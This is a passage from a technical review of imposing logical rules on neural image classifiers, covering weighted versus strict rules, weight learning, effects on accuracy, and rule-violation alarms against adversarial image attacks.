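The rewriting lets designers use standard software for Ising models. Ding and colleagues chose loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each label's probability from those of its neighbours. The result is exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. They also added a variable to enforce the rule that exactly one of a set of classes holds, a rule that a HEX graph cannot express.

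They tested the model on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, after replacing the specific labels on a share of the training pictures with the next broader ones. The network trained first with strict rules and then with weighted ones, using the same weight for every edge. In the test, it still had to name the specific class. When 90% of the training pictures had only a broader label, accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than with strict rules. The gain was 3 points at 95% and 8 points at 99%.

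This is surprising, because the WordNet hierarchy should have no exceptions. Ding and colleagues suggest that weaker rules make it easier to recover from early mistakes. A picture labelled only "dog" can raise the score of the wrong breed. In the example with dog, cat and husky, such a picture raises the husky score with a strength of 0.09 under strict rules, but only 0.01 if both rules have a weight of 0.4. That weight worked best on ImageNet when 99% of the pictures had broader labels.

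Another possible reason is that some of the exclusion rules were false. Ding and colleagues say they assumed that two labels exclude each other unless one contains the other. Taken literally, this would make "domestic animal" and "canine" mutually exclusive, although a dog is both.

High weights did not always give results close to those of strict rules. On ImageNet, the weighted model could do worse than the strict one at w = 6. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the approximate algorithm.

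They repeated the test on Animals with Attributes, training a single-layer network on 24,295 photographs of 40 kinds of animal and testing it on 6,180 photographs of the other ten. A second test used 64 attributes of everyday objects, with 20 classes for training and 12 others for testing. People had marked the attributes on each picture in this second test, so the researchers could average the marks to see how often a class showed an attribute.

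Weighted rules beat strict ones in both tests. The difference was statistically significant for weights from 0.4 to 6 on the animals and from 1.2 to 4 on the objects, so the exact weight mattered little. Letting the weights vary with the strength of each attribute added another 2 points on the animals and 1 on the objects.

The limit on each rule's influence may explain much of this gain. Consider two animals that differ in only one attribute, for which the network gives a score of s. Under strict rules, the attribute changes the comparison between them by s. Under weighted rules, it changes the comparison by

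log((e^s + e^(−w)) / (1 + e^(s − w)))

which always lies between −w and w. For hidden stripes with a score of −4, a weight of 1.5 reduces the effect from −4 to −1.4, so the other attributes can more easily outweigh the mistake. The same limit would apply where road-sign classifiers use attributes as a defence against attack.

Later work has also moved away from yes-or-no attributes. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) gives each animal a graded value for every attribute.

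### Learning the weights

A program can learn the weights from examples. For each rule, training changes the weight in proportion to

number of times the rule holds in the data − number of times the model expects it to hold

In the zebra example with w = 1.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.71 to the rule holding. A training picture labelled as a zebra with stripes raises the weight in proportion to 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, while one labelled as a zebra without stripes lowers it in proportion to 0.71. The weight settles when the predicted rate of exceptions matches the rate in the training data.

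Learning the weights this way requires labels for individual pictures. If every zebra picture is labeled "stripes" from a table, the rule never fails in the data, and training keeps raising its weight unless a penalty on large weights stops it. The program then cannot learn how often the stripes are out of sight. Ding and colleagues instead took the relative strengths from the attribute data and tried several values for one overall scale.

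The expected counts are also slow to compute when many objects are connected. Richardson and Domingos first estimated them by random sampling, and calculated that training on the university database would take 20 to 400 days on their computer. They switched to a shortcut that predicts each fact from the true values of related facts, and training took about 16 minutes. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, caution that this shortcut can give poor results when a prediction depends on a long chain of unknown facts. They also found that training is slow when some rules apply far more often than others, because an adjustment that suits one rule's weight is much too large for another's. Dividing each rule's adjustment by the number of times the rule holds sometimes solved this.

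Newer systems such as *XLOG* (2026) train each rule's weight together with the neural networks that supply the rule's inputs. Neural Markov logic networks replace handwritten rules with a network that scores whole assignments. But *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) notes that training them still depends on averages that are hard to compute, and the paper estimates these from samples.

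Learned weights may not carry over to larger scenes. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) shows that raising a weight and adding objects can have completely different effects. Each exception reduces a labeling's relative probability by the same factor, but the number of ways to have a few exceptions grows with the number of objects. A weight that almost eliminates exceptions among five objects may therefore allow many among 500.

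### What approximation costs

Weighted rules sometimes allow exact inference. In Ding and colleagues' animal graph, one variable represents all 50 animals and each attribute connects only to that variable. The graph therefore has no loops, and belief propagation gives exact probabilities. Ding and colleagues report that predictions took about as long as with strict rules.

Gibbs sampling is a common method for larger networks of rules. It changes one label at a time and counts how often each label is "yes". It works badly when rules have high weights. For example, if a song must be either "danceable" or "not danceable", the program can only switch answers by passing through an assignment that breaks the rule. It rarely does this when the weight is high, and never does if the rule is strict, so it may report near certainty about whichever answer it started with.

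Poon and Domingos (2006), in *Sound and Efficient Inference with Probabilistic and Deterministic Dependencies*, introduced MC-SAT to avoid this. At each step, it keeps each rule that currently holds with probability 1 − e^(−w), where w is the rule's weight. It then picks a random assignment that satisfies all the rules it kept. It keeps a rule of weight 1.5 about 78% of the time and always keeps a strict rule, so it can handle both. MC-SAT greatly outperformed Gibbs sampling in their tests, but its answers are still estimates.

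### Choosing between a strict and a weighted rule

If a violation would make the output unusable, as with a dangerous pair of medicines, the rule has to be strict. No weight can guarantee consistency for every input. In the zebra example, "stripes" is at least as probable as "zebra" only if

w ≥ score for zebra − score for stripes

This requires a weight of 3 when the score for stripes is −1 and 6 when it is −4, and another photograph could always require a larger weight.

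If a rule has exceptions, weighting it is usually better than enforcing it strictly, because a strict rule forces a mistake on each one. The designer needs evidence of how often exceptions occur, preferably from pictures like those the classifier will be used on. A rule that is simply false needs to be corrected or removed, since even with a low weight it would push the outputs the wrong way.

Sometimes the exception can be written into the rule. For example, zebra ∧ flank visible → stripes has far fewer exceptions than zebra → stripes. The longer rule needs another classifier to detect whether the flank is visible, and that classifier's mistakes would affect the result.

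A system can also combine strict rules for the hierarchy with weighted rules for attributes. It could then label a picture of a zebra behind a fence "zebra" and "animal" without "stripes", but never "zebra" without "animal".

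## Does enforcing consistency make predictions more accurate?

An ordinary classifier gives some of its probability to assignments that break the rules. If the rules are true, the correct assignment is never one of these, and conditioning on the rules moves their probability to the legal assignments. The correct assignment y* then has the probability

P(y* | rules) = P(y*) / P(legal)

where P(legal) is the total probability of the legal assignments. This total is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. In the running example it is 0.308, so conditioning makes every legal assignment 3.2 times as probable. "Dog and husky" rises from 0.24 to 0.79, and "cat" alone rises from 0.02 to 0.06.

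Researchers often score a probability model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct assignment. Conditioning lowers the log loss by 1.18 in this example, whatever the photograph shows, and this reduction equals the semantic loss. If the rules are true, a designer can therefore calculate how much they would improve the log loss on a set of photographs without knowing the correct labels.

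Ledaguenel and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no answers. If a designer picks a trained network's most probable legal assignment instead of applying a threshold of 0.5 to each label, any photograph whose labels were all correct under the threshold will stay correct. This is because, when the labels are independent, the threshold already gives the most probable of all assignments. If that assignment is correct, it is legal, so it is also the most probable legal one.

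Exact-match accuracy, the share of inputs with every label right, therefore can't fall. It can't rise by more than the share of answers that broke a rule, because only those answers change.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer conditions on the rules and then applies a threshold to each label. Suppose a network gives a picture of a teapot a score of −0.1 for dog and for each of three mutually exclusive dog breeds. Applying the ordinary threshold to these scores correctly rejects all four labels, which is also the most probable legal assignment. But conditioning on the rules raises the probability of dog from 0.48 to 0.77, because three other legal assignments pair dog with a breed, and the threshold would then label the teapot a dog.

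### Why single labels can get worse

Neither result rules out worse predictions for individual labels. If the photograph in the running example shows a cat, conditioning triples the probability of the fully correct answer, but the probability of the label "cat" falls from 0.62 to 0.06. Most of the original 0.62 came from illegal assignments that combined cat with dog or husky. The yes-or-no answer also gets worse, changing from "dog, cat and husky", with one label right, to "dog and husky", with none right.

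This happens because conditioning gives the highest probability to the legal assignment that the scores support most. Here, the high scores for dog and husky outweigh the score for cat.

A gentler correction can't increase the total squared error across the labels. It moves the three probabilities to the nearest point where husky is no more probable than dog, and dog and cat add up to at most 1. In the running example, that point is 0.66 for dog, 0.34 for cat and 0.66 for husky. The points that meet these conditions form a convex set, meaning a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set, and the correct answer is one of those points.

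The table gives the sum of the squared errors for the three labels. Lower is better.

| photograph | separate sigmoids | nearest consistent point | conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| cat | 1.45 | 1.32 | 2.30 |

Conditioning improves predictions far more than the gentler correction does when the photograph shows a husky, but it makes them worse when the photograph shows a cat. Its average effect on the accuracy of single labels depends on how often the scores favour the right interpretation, which has to be measured.

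### How often networks break the rules

Enforcement can help most when violations are common. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six networks on the driving videos with 243 rules, at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule even at the best threshold, 0.1, and this rose to 99% at 0.9. *Machine Learning with Requirements* gives a slightly lower minimum of 89% for the same results. It also describes a medical model whose predictions sometimes imply that a patient's risk is lower over a longer period than over a shorter one, which is impossible if the risk is cumulative.

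Many of the violations at high thresholds probably come from missing labels. The network assigns fewer labels as the threshold rises, and some rules require a label to be present.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then built nine versions of each network that used the rules in training, in a final correction, or in both. For every network, at least one version was more accurate than the original. They measured accuracy by frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The score is higher when a network ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, and a detection counts only if its box around the object overlaps the true box enough.

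The best network originally broke a rule in at least 92% of its predictions. When the rules were used both to train it and to correct its predictions, it broke none, and its score rose from 30.78 to 31.81. Under a stricter test of overlap, the score rose from 15.98 to 17.27.

These gains are small given how many violations were removed, and with nine versions to choose from, chance may account for part of them. One reason may be that a prediction with 41 labels counts as a violation even if only one label is wrong, so correcting it may change very little. The correction may also change a label that was right. Rules about labels can't help when the network has drawn the box in the wrong place.

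### When every training picture has its full label

Deng and colleagues found that the HEX model was no more accurate than softmax on ImageNet when all 1.2 million training pictures were labeled with their specific class. Both models chose the right class out of 1,000 for 62.6% of test pictures.

The model's design explains this. The researchers fixed the scores of all the broader labels at zero, because learning them slowed training and did not help significantly. With those scores fixed and every picture labelled with its specific class, the HEX model differs from softmax only by a constant in the denominator. The rules added nothing because the labels were already as specific as possible and the test scored only the specific class.

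Ledaguenel and colleagues did find gains with fully labelled pictures. They used three collections:

- MNIST, with the rule that exactly one digit holds
- CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs with 100 specific classes and 20 broader ones
- a sample of 100 ImageNet classes, which made 271 labels with the broader classes above them

For each collection, the researchers compared four methods on networks of several sizes: using no rules, using the semantic loss, conditioning on the rules in both training and prediction, and conditioning on them only in prediction. The two conditioning methods had significantly higher exact-match accuracy than the other two on all three collections.

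The gains shrank as the networks grew, but levelled off above zero. This suggests that larger networks learn many of the rules from the data but still benefit from correction. The image networks for the two hierarchies were DenseNets, a 2017 design, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

The comparison also depends on how the network without rules chooses its answer. Suppose a network gives a messy handwritten 3 a probability of 0.45 for "3", 0.30 for "8" and very little for the other digits. A threshold of 0.5 rejects every digit, which counts as a mistake. Conditioning on the rule that exactly one digit is correct gives "3", but so does an ordinary softmax classifier. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that conditioning on this rule is equivalent to using softmax.

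Something similar may explain part of the gain on CIFAR-100. Using a softmax over the 100 specific classes and then looking up the broader class would also always give consistent predictions. The four methods did not include this simple alternative, so it is unclear how much conditioning would improve on it.

Conditioning in training as well as prediction mainly made the networks learn faster. Its advantage over conditioning only in prediction was largest in the first passes through the data and then became much smaller. The simpler method, conditioning only in prediction, lets a designer change the rules without retraining the network. It also only requires finding the most probable legal assignment, which is sometimes feasible when computing exact probabilities is not.

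### When labels are missing

The rules can help more when training pictures have only broad labels. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving some of the ImageNet training pictures only a broader label, as Ding and colleagues later did. The network still had to name the specific class.

The experiment compared the HEX model with three others. The first was a softmax trained without the pictures that had broad labels. The second was a softmax over all the labels, which made "dog" and "husky" mutually exclusive. The third used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct.

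| share of pictures with a broad label | softmax, specific labels only | softmax, all labels | separate classifiers | HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 21.0% | 58.2% |
| 90% | 26.2% | 52.9% | 9.3% | 55.3% |
| 95% | 16.0% | 50.8% | 5.6% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 41.5% | 1.0% | 41.5% |

At 90%, the HEX model was 29 percentage points more accurate than the softmax that ignored the broad labels. The softmax over all labels gained about 27 of those points without any rules, so most of the improvement came from using the additional pictures. The correct relations between the labels added 2.4 points at 90% and nothing at 99%.

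Treating "dog" and "husky" as mutually exclusive works surprisingly well. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because most pictures labelled "dog" show a breed other than husky, so using them as evidence against "husky" is usually right. The HEX model uses pictures labelled "dog" as weak evidence for every breed. Under either method, these pictures probably also help the network learn general features, such as fur and ears.

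The separate classifiers did worst, even though they also learned from the broad labels. Deng and colleagues think this happened because their scores were not comparable between classes, partly because some classes had many more positive examples than others.

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested fuzzy-logic penalties on three collections in which only 30% of the training pictures had labels. The collections were ANIMALS, with 33 labels for species and their properties; CIFAR-100, with all 120 of its labels; and PASCAL-Part, with 64 labels for objects and their parts. In ANIMALS and PASCAL-Part, the labelled pictures were also missing 90% and 70% of their yes-or-no labels, respectively.

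The researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers. They measured F1, which combines the share of the network's predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that it predicts. They also scored the main labels separately, using accuracy for the species and the specific CIFAR-100 classes, and F1 for the whole objects.

| collection | F1, no rules | F1, with rules | main labels, no rules | main labels, with rules |
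|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.3% | 64.0% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| PASCAL-Part | 69.1% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 75.0% |

On CIFAR-100, F1 rose by 4.7 points, but accuracy on the specific classes rose by only 1.1. Gains on the broader classes can't easily explain the difference, because those classes make up only a sixth of the labels in the average. They would have had to improve by about 28 points to produce the whole rise in F1.

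A more likely explanation is that F1 uses a threshold of 0.5, whereas accuracy uses the highest-scoring specific class. Some rules required at least one main label and others prevented several at once, and the researchers gave these rules extra weight to push the network towards a definite answer. This could raise a correct label's score from 0.4 to 0.6, which would improve F1 but not change accuracy if that label already had the highest score.

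Putting more weight on the rules did not always help. In another test on PASCAL-Part, Melacci and colleagues retrained only the final layer. The average penalty for broken rules on the test pictures was 2.73 after training without rules, 1.74 with a moderate weight and 0.74 with a high weight. F1 on whole objects rose from 73.8% to 75.9% with the moderate weight, then fell to 69.5% with the high weight. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. Beyond some point, the network satisfied more rules by fitting the labels less well.

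Melacci and colleagues argue that rules add information in training only if some labels are missing, because complete labels already reflect the relations between classes. The ImageNet results fit this, as do the earlier MNIST results, where the semantic loss helped greatly when few pictures had labels but hardly at all when every picture did. However, the network can learn a relation from complete labels only if there are enough examples.

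### When examples are scarce

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested their hierarchy layer on 20 collections with complete labels but few examples. Sixteen cover gene functions, and the others cover medical images, microalgae and emails. A typical gene collection has about 1,600 training examples and either 499 or more than 4,000 labels, which means many labels must have very few examples.

They scored each system from 0 to 1 by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes accuracy over all thresholds. C-HMCNN had the best score on 17 of the 20 collections. Its lead over the strongest earlier system was often small (0.255 against 0.252 on one gene collection) but much larger on the microalgae (0.758 against 0.530). The earlier systems also used the hierarchy, so these results compare ways of using rules and don't show how much rules improve accuracy over having none.

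A further test on eight of the gene collections helps to separate consistency from training. It compared three versions of the same network:

- trained without the layer, which corrected the outputs afterwards
- trained with the layer and the ordinary loss
- trained with the layer and its matching loss, which stops a wrong narrow label from getting credit for a correct broad one

All three were perfectly consistent, but the third scored highest on every collection, averaging 0.26 against about 0.24 for the first two. The improvement must therefore have come from how the network learned, not from greater consistency.

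The matching loss also made the scores vary less between training runs. In a demonstration with nine overlapping rectangles as classes, the layer scored between 0.871 and 0.990 over ten training runs with the ordinary loss, and between 0.964 and 0.990 with the matching loss. With the ordinary loss, mistakes about narrow classes sometimes spread to the broad classes above them.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also tested CCN, their system for rules with several conditions, on 16 datasets of music, genes, images and text. A program found between 1 and 344 rules for each dataset by searching the data for labels that regularly occur together. CCN had a better average rank on all six measures of accuracy than four earlier methods whose outputs the researchers corrected to satisfy the same rules.

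Some of CCN's advantage in this comparison may come from its neural network rather than the rules, since at least three of the other methods used logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. The rules are also regularities in a particular collection, so some may be correlations that don't hold elsewhere.

### Consistency without accuracy

In tests on artificial data, Lazzari and colleagues found that near-perfect consistency can leave accuracy unchanged or even accompany a large drop. They trained networks on 1,000 examples from each of the four collections and tested them on 500 more. In the main task, each network had to predict both the classes and the relations.

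The comparison included DeepProbLog, an earlier system that feeds the outputs of neural networks into a logic program. The table shows exact-match accuracy.

| collection | ordinary network | semantic loss | probabilistic layer | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 13% | 13–14% | 22% | 3% |
| second | 31% | 31% | 50% | 5% |
| third | 6% | 6% | 26% | 2% |
| fourth | 16% | 15% | 29% | 2% |

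On the first collection, the ordinary network gave consistent answers 29% of the time. The semantic loss raised this to at least 98%, but exact-match accuracy hardly changed. In most cases, the network had evidently replaced an inconsistent answer with one that was consistent but still wrong.

DeepProbLog's results show that a system can follow almost every rule and still be wrong most of the time. It was consistent in at least 99.8% of cases on every collection, yet it was much less accurate than the ordinary network. Lazzari and colleagues had to write a special version of the rules for it, because its logic differs from that of the ontology. They also gave every system the same 30 passes through the data, which may not have suited DeepProbLog. Its poor accuracy therefore isn't strong evidence against the method.

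The semantic probabilistic layer was fully consistent and more accurate than the ordinary network. Its F1 was only slightly higher on the first collection, at 0.67 against 0.65, but on the other three F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.78, from 0.28 to 0.53 and from 0.54 to 0.62.

These gains may not come from the rules alone. The layer can represent dependencies between labels that the ordinary network treats as independent. Conditioning the ordinary network's outputs on the rules would have shown how much consistency contributes by itself, but the researchers did not test this.

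When the classes were known and the networks predicted only the relations, those with the layer were more accurate on most collections. On the fourth, exact-match accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.2%, even though consistency rose from 89% to 100%. This is compatible with the proof by Ledaguenel and colleagues, which covers a correction to a network that is already trained. A network trained with the layer learns different scores, so it can get wrong some examples that the ordinary network got right.

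### Exact matches, single labels and serious mistakes

Whether rules seem to help can depend on the measure of accuracy. In the earlier test with paths through a grid, the semantic loss made many more paths completely correct but slightly lowered accuracy on individual connections. This is a large improvement if only complete paths are useful, but a slight decline if someone uses each connection separately.

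The best answer for one measure may also be a poor answer for another. In the earlier example with three mutually exclusive breeds, conditioning gave dog a probability of 0.90 and each breed 0.27. If those probabilities are accurate, the two most natural answers compare as follows:

| answer | chance that every label is right | expected number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and one of the breeds | 27% | 1.37 |
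| "dog" alone | 10% | 0.90 |

Naming a breed is better when the whole set of labels must match exactly, but answering only "dog" is better when each label is scored separately, because a breed guess is usually wrong. Both answers follow the rules, so the rules don't determine which one to give.

Counting wrong labels can also hide differences between methods when few labels apply to each input, because answering "no" to every label would still get most of them right. On one collection of news articles with 101 possible labels, CCN and the strongest earlier method both got 2.2% of labels wrong, or about two per article. But on a measure of the overlap between predicted and true labels, CCN scored 0.31 and the earlier method 0.22.

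Mistaking a husky for a beagle is less serious than mistaking it for a teapot, because the labels "dog" and "animal" are still right. The ImageNet test counts both mistakes as equally wrong, so it can't show whether the HEX model's remaining mistakes became less serious.

Consistent probabilities can help avoid serious mistakes, because a designer can use a broad label when the narrow ones are uncertain. In the example with three breeds, a program that requires a probability of at least 0.8 would output "dog" without naming a breed. But conditioning can also make a mistake more serious. In the running example, it removes the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat and leaves only labels for a different animal.

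### Fog, blur and other changed conditions

In the tests described above, the training and test examples came from the same collections, so the tests measure accuracy on inputs similar to the training examples. The gains may be larger or smaller in fog or with a cheaper camera. A later section covers tests of road-sign classifiers that included corrupted pictures.

The two proofs about fully correct answers hold for any scores a network produces, as long as the rules are true, so they still apply in fog. But the size of the benefit depends on which scores the fog changes.

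Suppose a photograph shows a husky and fog lowers the score for dog from 1 to −1, while cat stays at 0.5 and husky at 2. Applying a separate threshold to each score gives "cat and husky", which gets two of the three labels wrong. Because the high score for husky outweighs the low score for dog, the most probable assignment that obeys the rules is "dog and husky", which gets all three right.

If fog instead raises the score for cat to 4, the most probable legal assignment is "cat" alone, and all three labels are wrong. Separate thresholds would give "dog, cat and husky", where only "cat" is wrong. Enforcing rules can therefore correct for errors in some scores if the others remain reliable, but it can also let one large error make every label wrong.

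New conditions can also make the rules themselves false. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the driving rules that every human label in their videos satisfied, but roads elsewhere may have exceptions missing from those videos. A strict rule that taxis are yellow might hold for every training photograph from New York but would rule out the correct description of a black taxi in London, even in a clear photograph.

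## Can contradictions between outputs reveal an attack?

Enforcement replaces an output that breaks a rule with one that obeys it. A designer can instead have the program treat the contradiction as a possible sign of an attack and reject the input. This could work as a defence because an attacker often cares about only one label. If someone alters a photograph of a motorbike so that a network labels it "cat", the other labels may still describe a motorbike.

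Attacks on one output tend to disturb others. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) altered photographs of faces to fool a classifier that predicts gender. Although the attack did not target a separate classifier that detects glasses, that classifier's accuracy fell from 98.69% to 88.42%. No rule connects gender with glasses, so checking for contradictions would not catch these mistakes, but a similar side effect on related labels could break a rule.

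### Rejecting inputs that break the rules

Melacci and colleagues use their fuzzy-logic penalty, which they also use in training, as the alarm. They explain the idea with four labels and four rules:

- cat → animal
- motorbike → vehicle
- vehicle → ¬animal
- cat ∨ animal ∨ motorbike ∨ vehicle

Only four of the 16 possible assignments are legal: "animal" with or without "cat", and "vehicle" with or without "motorbike".

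For each photograph, the program adds up the penalties for all the rules. If c, a, m and v are the outputs for cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle, the product norm gives

penalty = c(1 − a) + m(1 − v) + va + (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − v)

The program rejects the photograph if the penalty exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the program rejects about 10% of the validation data, which are ordinary examples kept out of training. The table applies the formula to some invented outputs.

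| photograph | cat | animal | motorbike | vehicle | penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered motorbike | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| motorbike altered to look like a cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| animal altered to hide it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| fake cat that still looks like a vehicle | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| motorbike altered to look like a cat and an animal | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

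With a threshold of 0.2, the program would accept the unaltered motorbike and reject the next three photographs. The first fake cat breaks the rule that cats are animals. The hidden animal has no label, which breaks the last rule. The second fake cat breaks a rule whether or not the network also labels it "animal", because a cat must be an animal and a vehicle can't be one.

The program would accept the last photograph because its four labels are consistent with each other, even though all of them are wrong. It would also miss an attack that removed only "motorbike" and left "vehicle", because the rules allow "vehicle" without "motorbike".

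The rule that requires at least one label matters because the other three are satisfied when every answer is "no". Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to rules that require a label. In their tests, the rule about the main classes had ten times the weight of the others.

The alarm needs no examples of attacks, and no extra training if the network already predicts all the labels. But rejecting 10% of ordinary inputs is a serious drawback when attacks are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 is an attack and the alarm detects 93% of attacks, fewer than 1% of the photographs it rejects will be attacks.

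### Results for two kinds of attacker

Melacci and colleagues tested the alarm on ANIMALS, CIFAR-100 and PASCAL-Part against an uninformed attacker and an informed one. The uninformed attacker knew neither the rules nor the network's internal values, and used a substitute network trained on similar data to alter photographs. Photographs altered this way often fool the original network too. The informed attacker knew the network, the rules and the alarm, and looked for alterations that caused a mistake while keeping the penalty low.

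The table shows results for networks trained with the rules. The score is the percentage of altered photographs that the network classified correctly or, in the last column, that the alarm rejected.

| collection | attacker | score without alarm | score with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | uninformed | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| ANIMALS | informed | 31.7% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | uninformed | 51.6% | 60.2% |
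| CIFAR-100 | informed | 31.4% | 37.6% |

On ANIMALS, the uninformed attacker caused mistakes on 23.3% of the photographs. The alarm caught about 93% of these mistakes, missing those on only 1.7% of the photographs. The informed attacker got 39.3% of the photographs past both the network and the alarm. On unaltered photographs, the alarm lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 93.2%, because a rejected photograph counts as a mistake.

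The scoring method probably overstates the alarm's benefit on CIFAR-100. It counts rejecting an altered photograph as a success even if the network would have misclassified that photograph without the attack, and the network classified only 60.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The Square attack hardly fooled the network, leaving accuracy at 60.1%, but the alarm still raised the score to 67.0%, a gain of 6.9 points. The gains of 8.6 and 6.2 points in the table are about the same size, so they are weak evidence that the alarm detects attacks on CIFAR-100.

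The alarm also helped on PASCAL-Part, but it worked better on networks trained without the rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognizing small parts of objects, such as a handlebar. On all three collections, the alarm helped much less against the informed attacker.

An informed attacker can always avoid the alarm by altering the photograph enough. On ANIMALS, attackers had to alter photographs more to cause the same loss of accuracy when the network had trained with the rules. On CIFAR-100, this was true only for small alterations. Even a larger alteration may be hard to see, however. In one example, an informed and an uninformed attack each changed the network's answer for an albatross to "ostrich", and both altered photographs looked essentially unchanged to a person. The uninformed attack left the penalty above the threshold. In the informed attack, the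 penalty rose at first and then fell below the threshold, while the answer remained "ostrich".

Neural rejection, an earlier method that uses no rules, did about as well as the rule-based alarm on networks trained without the rules. It rejects inputs whose internal features are unlike those of the training examples. On ANIMALS, it scored 91.0% against the uninformed attacker and 37.3% against the informed one, compared with 88.9% and 39.3% for the rule-based alarm. It also left accuracy on unaltered photographs at 98.6%, while the rule-based alarm reduced it to 92.7%. When the network had also been trained with the rules, the rule-based alarm did better than neural rejection against both attackers.

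The alarm's effectiveness also depends on the quality of the rules. Removing the ANIMALS rules about mammals and birds made it less effective against the uninformed attacker. Introducing four false rules, by adding new ones or altering existing ones, also weakened it, but it remained useful because the program averages over many rules.

### When the labels go wrong together

The alarm works only if attacks make the outputs disagree. Melacci and colleagues call outputs "strongly paired" if they follow the rules about equally well on the training data and just outside it. To measure this, they compare two averages:

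gap = |average penalty near the training data − average penalty on the training data|

If the gap is close to zero, a low penalty doesn't show that an input is ordinary, and the alarm can't separate altered photographs from unaltered ones.

This seems to have happened on CIFAR-100, where the rules mainly link each specific class to a broader one. Successful attacks often produced a wrong specific class and the broader class it belongs to. The ANIMALS rules connect species with many properties, such as hooves and black stripes, so an attack has more ways to cause a contradiction.

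Some attacks produce mistakes that are consistent with the rules, even though the attacks don't use the rules. APGD-CE, a standard attack, looks for alterations that make the network confidently wrong. Melacci and colleagues tried it on an ANIMALS network in which only the last layer was trained, with the rules included in the training. When the attacker had access to the network, the score with the alarm was 47.8% for APGD-CE, compared with 56.8% for their own attack, which is designed to satisfy the rules. When the attacker used a substitute network, the scores were 56.0% for APGD-CE and 91.2% for their own attack. The alarm's success against attackers who use a substitute network therefore depends heavily on which attack they choose.

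*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) suggests how such consistent mistakes can arise. A network may recognize a stop sign partly by detecting red and an octagon. An attack that makes the network miss the red can therefore make it miss the stop sign too. The outputs still satisfy the rule red ∧ octagon → stop sign, because the condition "red" is now false.

Dankworth and Schwalbe propose deliberately searching for contradictions. For example, a program could look for a change to a picture that leaves "stop sign" in place but removes "octagon", then add the altered picture to the training data. Small classifiers attached to the network's hidden layers would detect the properties. They hypothesize that this would make networks more consistent and more robust, but did not test it.

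### Enforcing the rules can silence the alarm

Hard enforcement is the extreme case of pairing. It makes every final output obey the rules, so an alarm that checks the final outputs for violations will never go off.

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) gives an example with two handwritten digits from 1 to 4 that must add up to 5. The pictures show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the first digit a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "2". The second picture is hard to read, so the network gives all four digits nearly equal probabilities, with "4" very slightly ahead. Its answer is (1, 4), which is correct and obeys the rule.

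An attacker then alters the first picture so that the probabilities for "1" and "2" swap. Without enforcement, the answer becomes (2, 4). The second digit is still right, and the sum of 6 breaks the rule, which reveals a problem. With enforcement, the answer becomes (2, 3), with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits are wrong, but the answer satisfies the rule, so it doesn't reveal the error.

A designer can avoid this by checking the network's outputs before the enforcement layer changes them, though the method of checking matters. In Teso's example, the attack changes the most probable digits from a legal pair to an illegal one, so checking those digits reveals it. But the total probability of all the legal pairs is about 0.25 both before and after the attack, so an alarm based on the semantic loss, which depends only on this total, would not detect the attack.

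The network's own outputs must also be consistent on ordinary inputs, and they may not be if it was trained with an enforcement layer. On the smaller Warcraft grid, for example, an alarm that checked the uncorrected paths of the network trained with CASPER would have rejected about 40% of ordinary maps.

Soft enforcement can help the alarm if it makes the outputs consistent on ordinary inputs but not on altered ones. On ANIMALS, training with the rules reduced the average penalty on unaltered test photographs from 0.38 to 0.09, and the alarm caught 93% of the uninformed attacker's successful alterations, up from 77%. The PASCAL-Part results show that soft enforcement doesn't always help the alarm.

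### Changing the related labels too

*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) studied attackers who take the rules into account. It used Pascal-VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labels, and added 15 broader labels from WordNet. Its check rejects a photograph if a broad label is present without any of the narrower labels below it. For example, the check rejects a photograph with no other vehicles if an attack removes "bicycle" from its labels but leaves "wheeled vehicle".

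The researchers chose one label in each photograph and altered the photograph to remove that label. Every attack had the same small limit on how much it could change each pixel. The table shows the results for one network, ML-GCN. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that the check caught.

| labels the attack changes | other labels | attacks that succeeded | successful attacks caught |
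|---|---|---|---|
| the chosen label | held fixed | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| the chosen label | free to change | 100% | 71.9% |
| the chosen label and related labels | held fixed | 100% | 0% |
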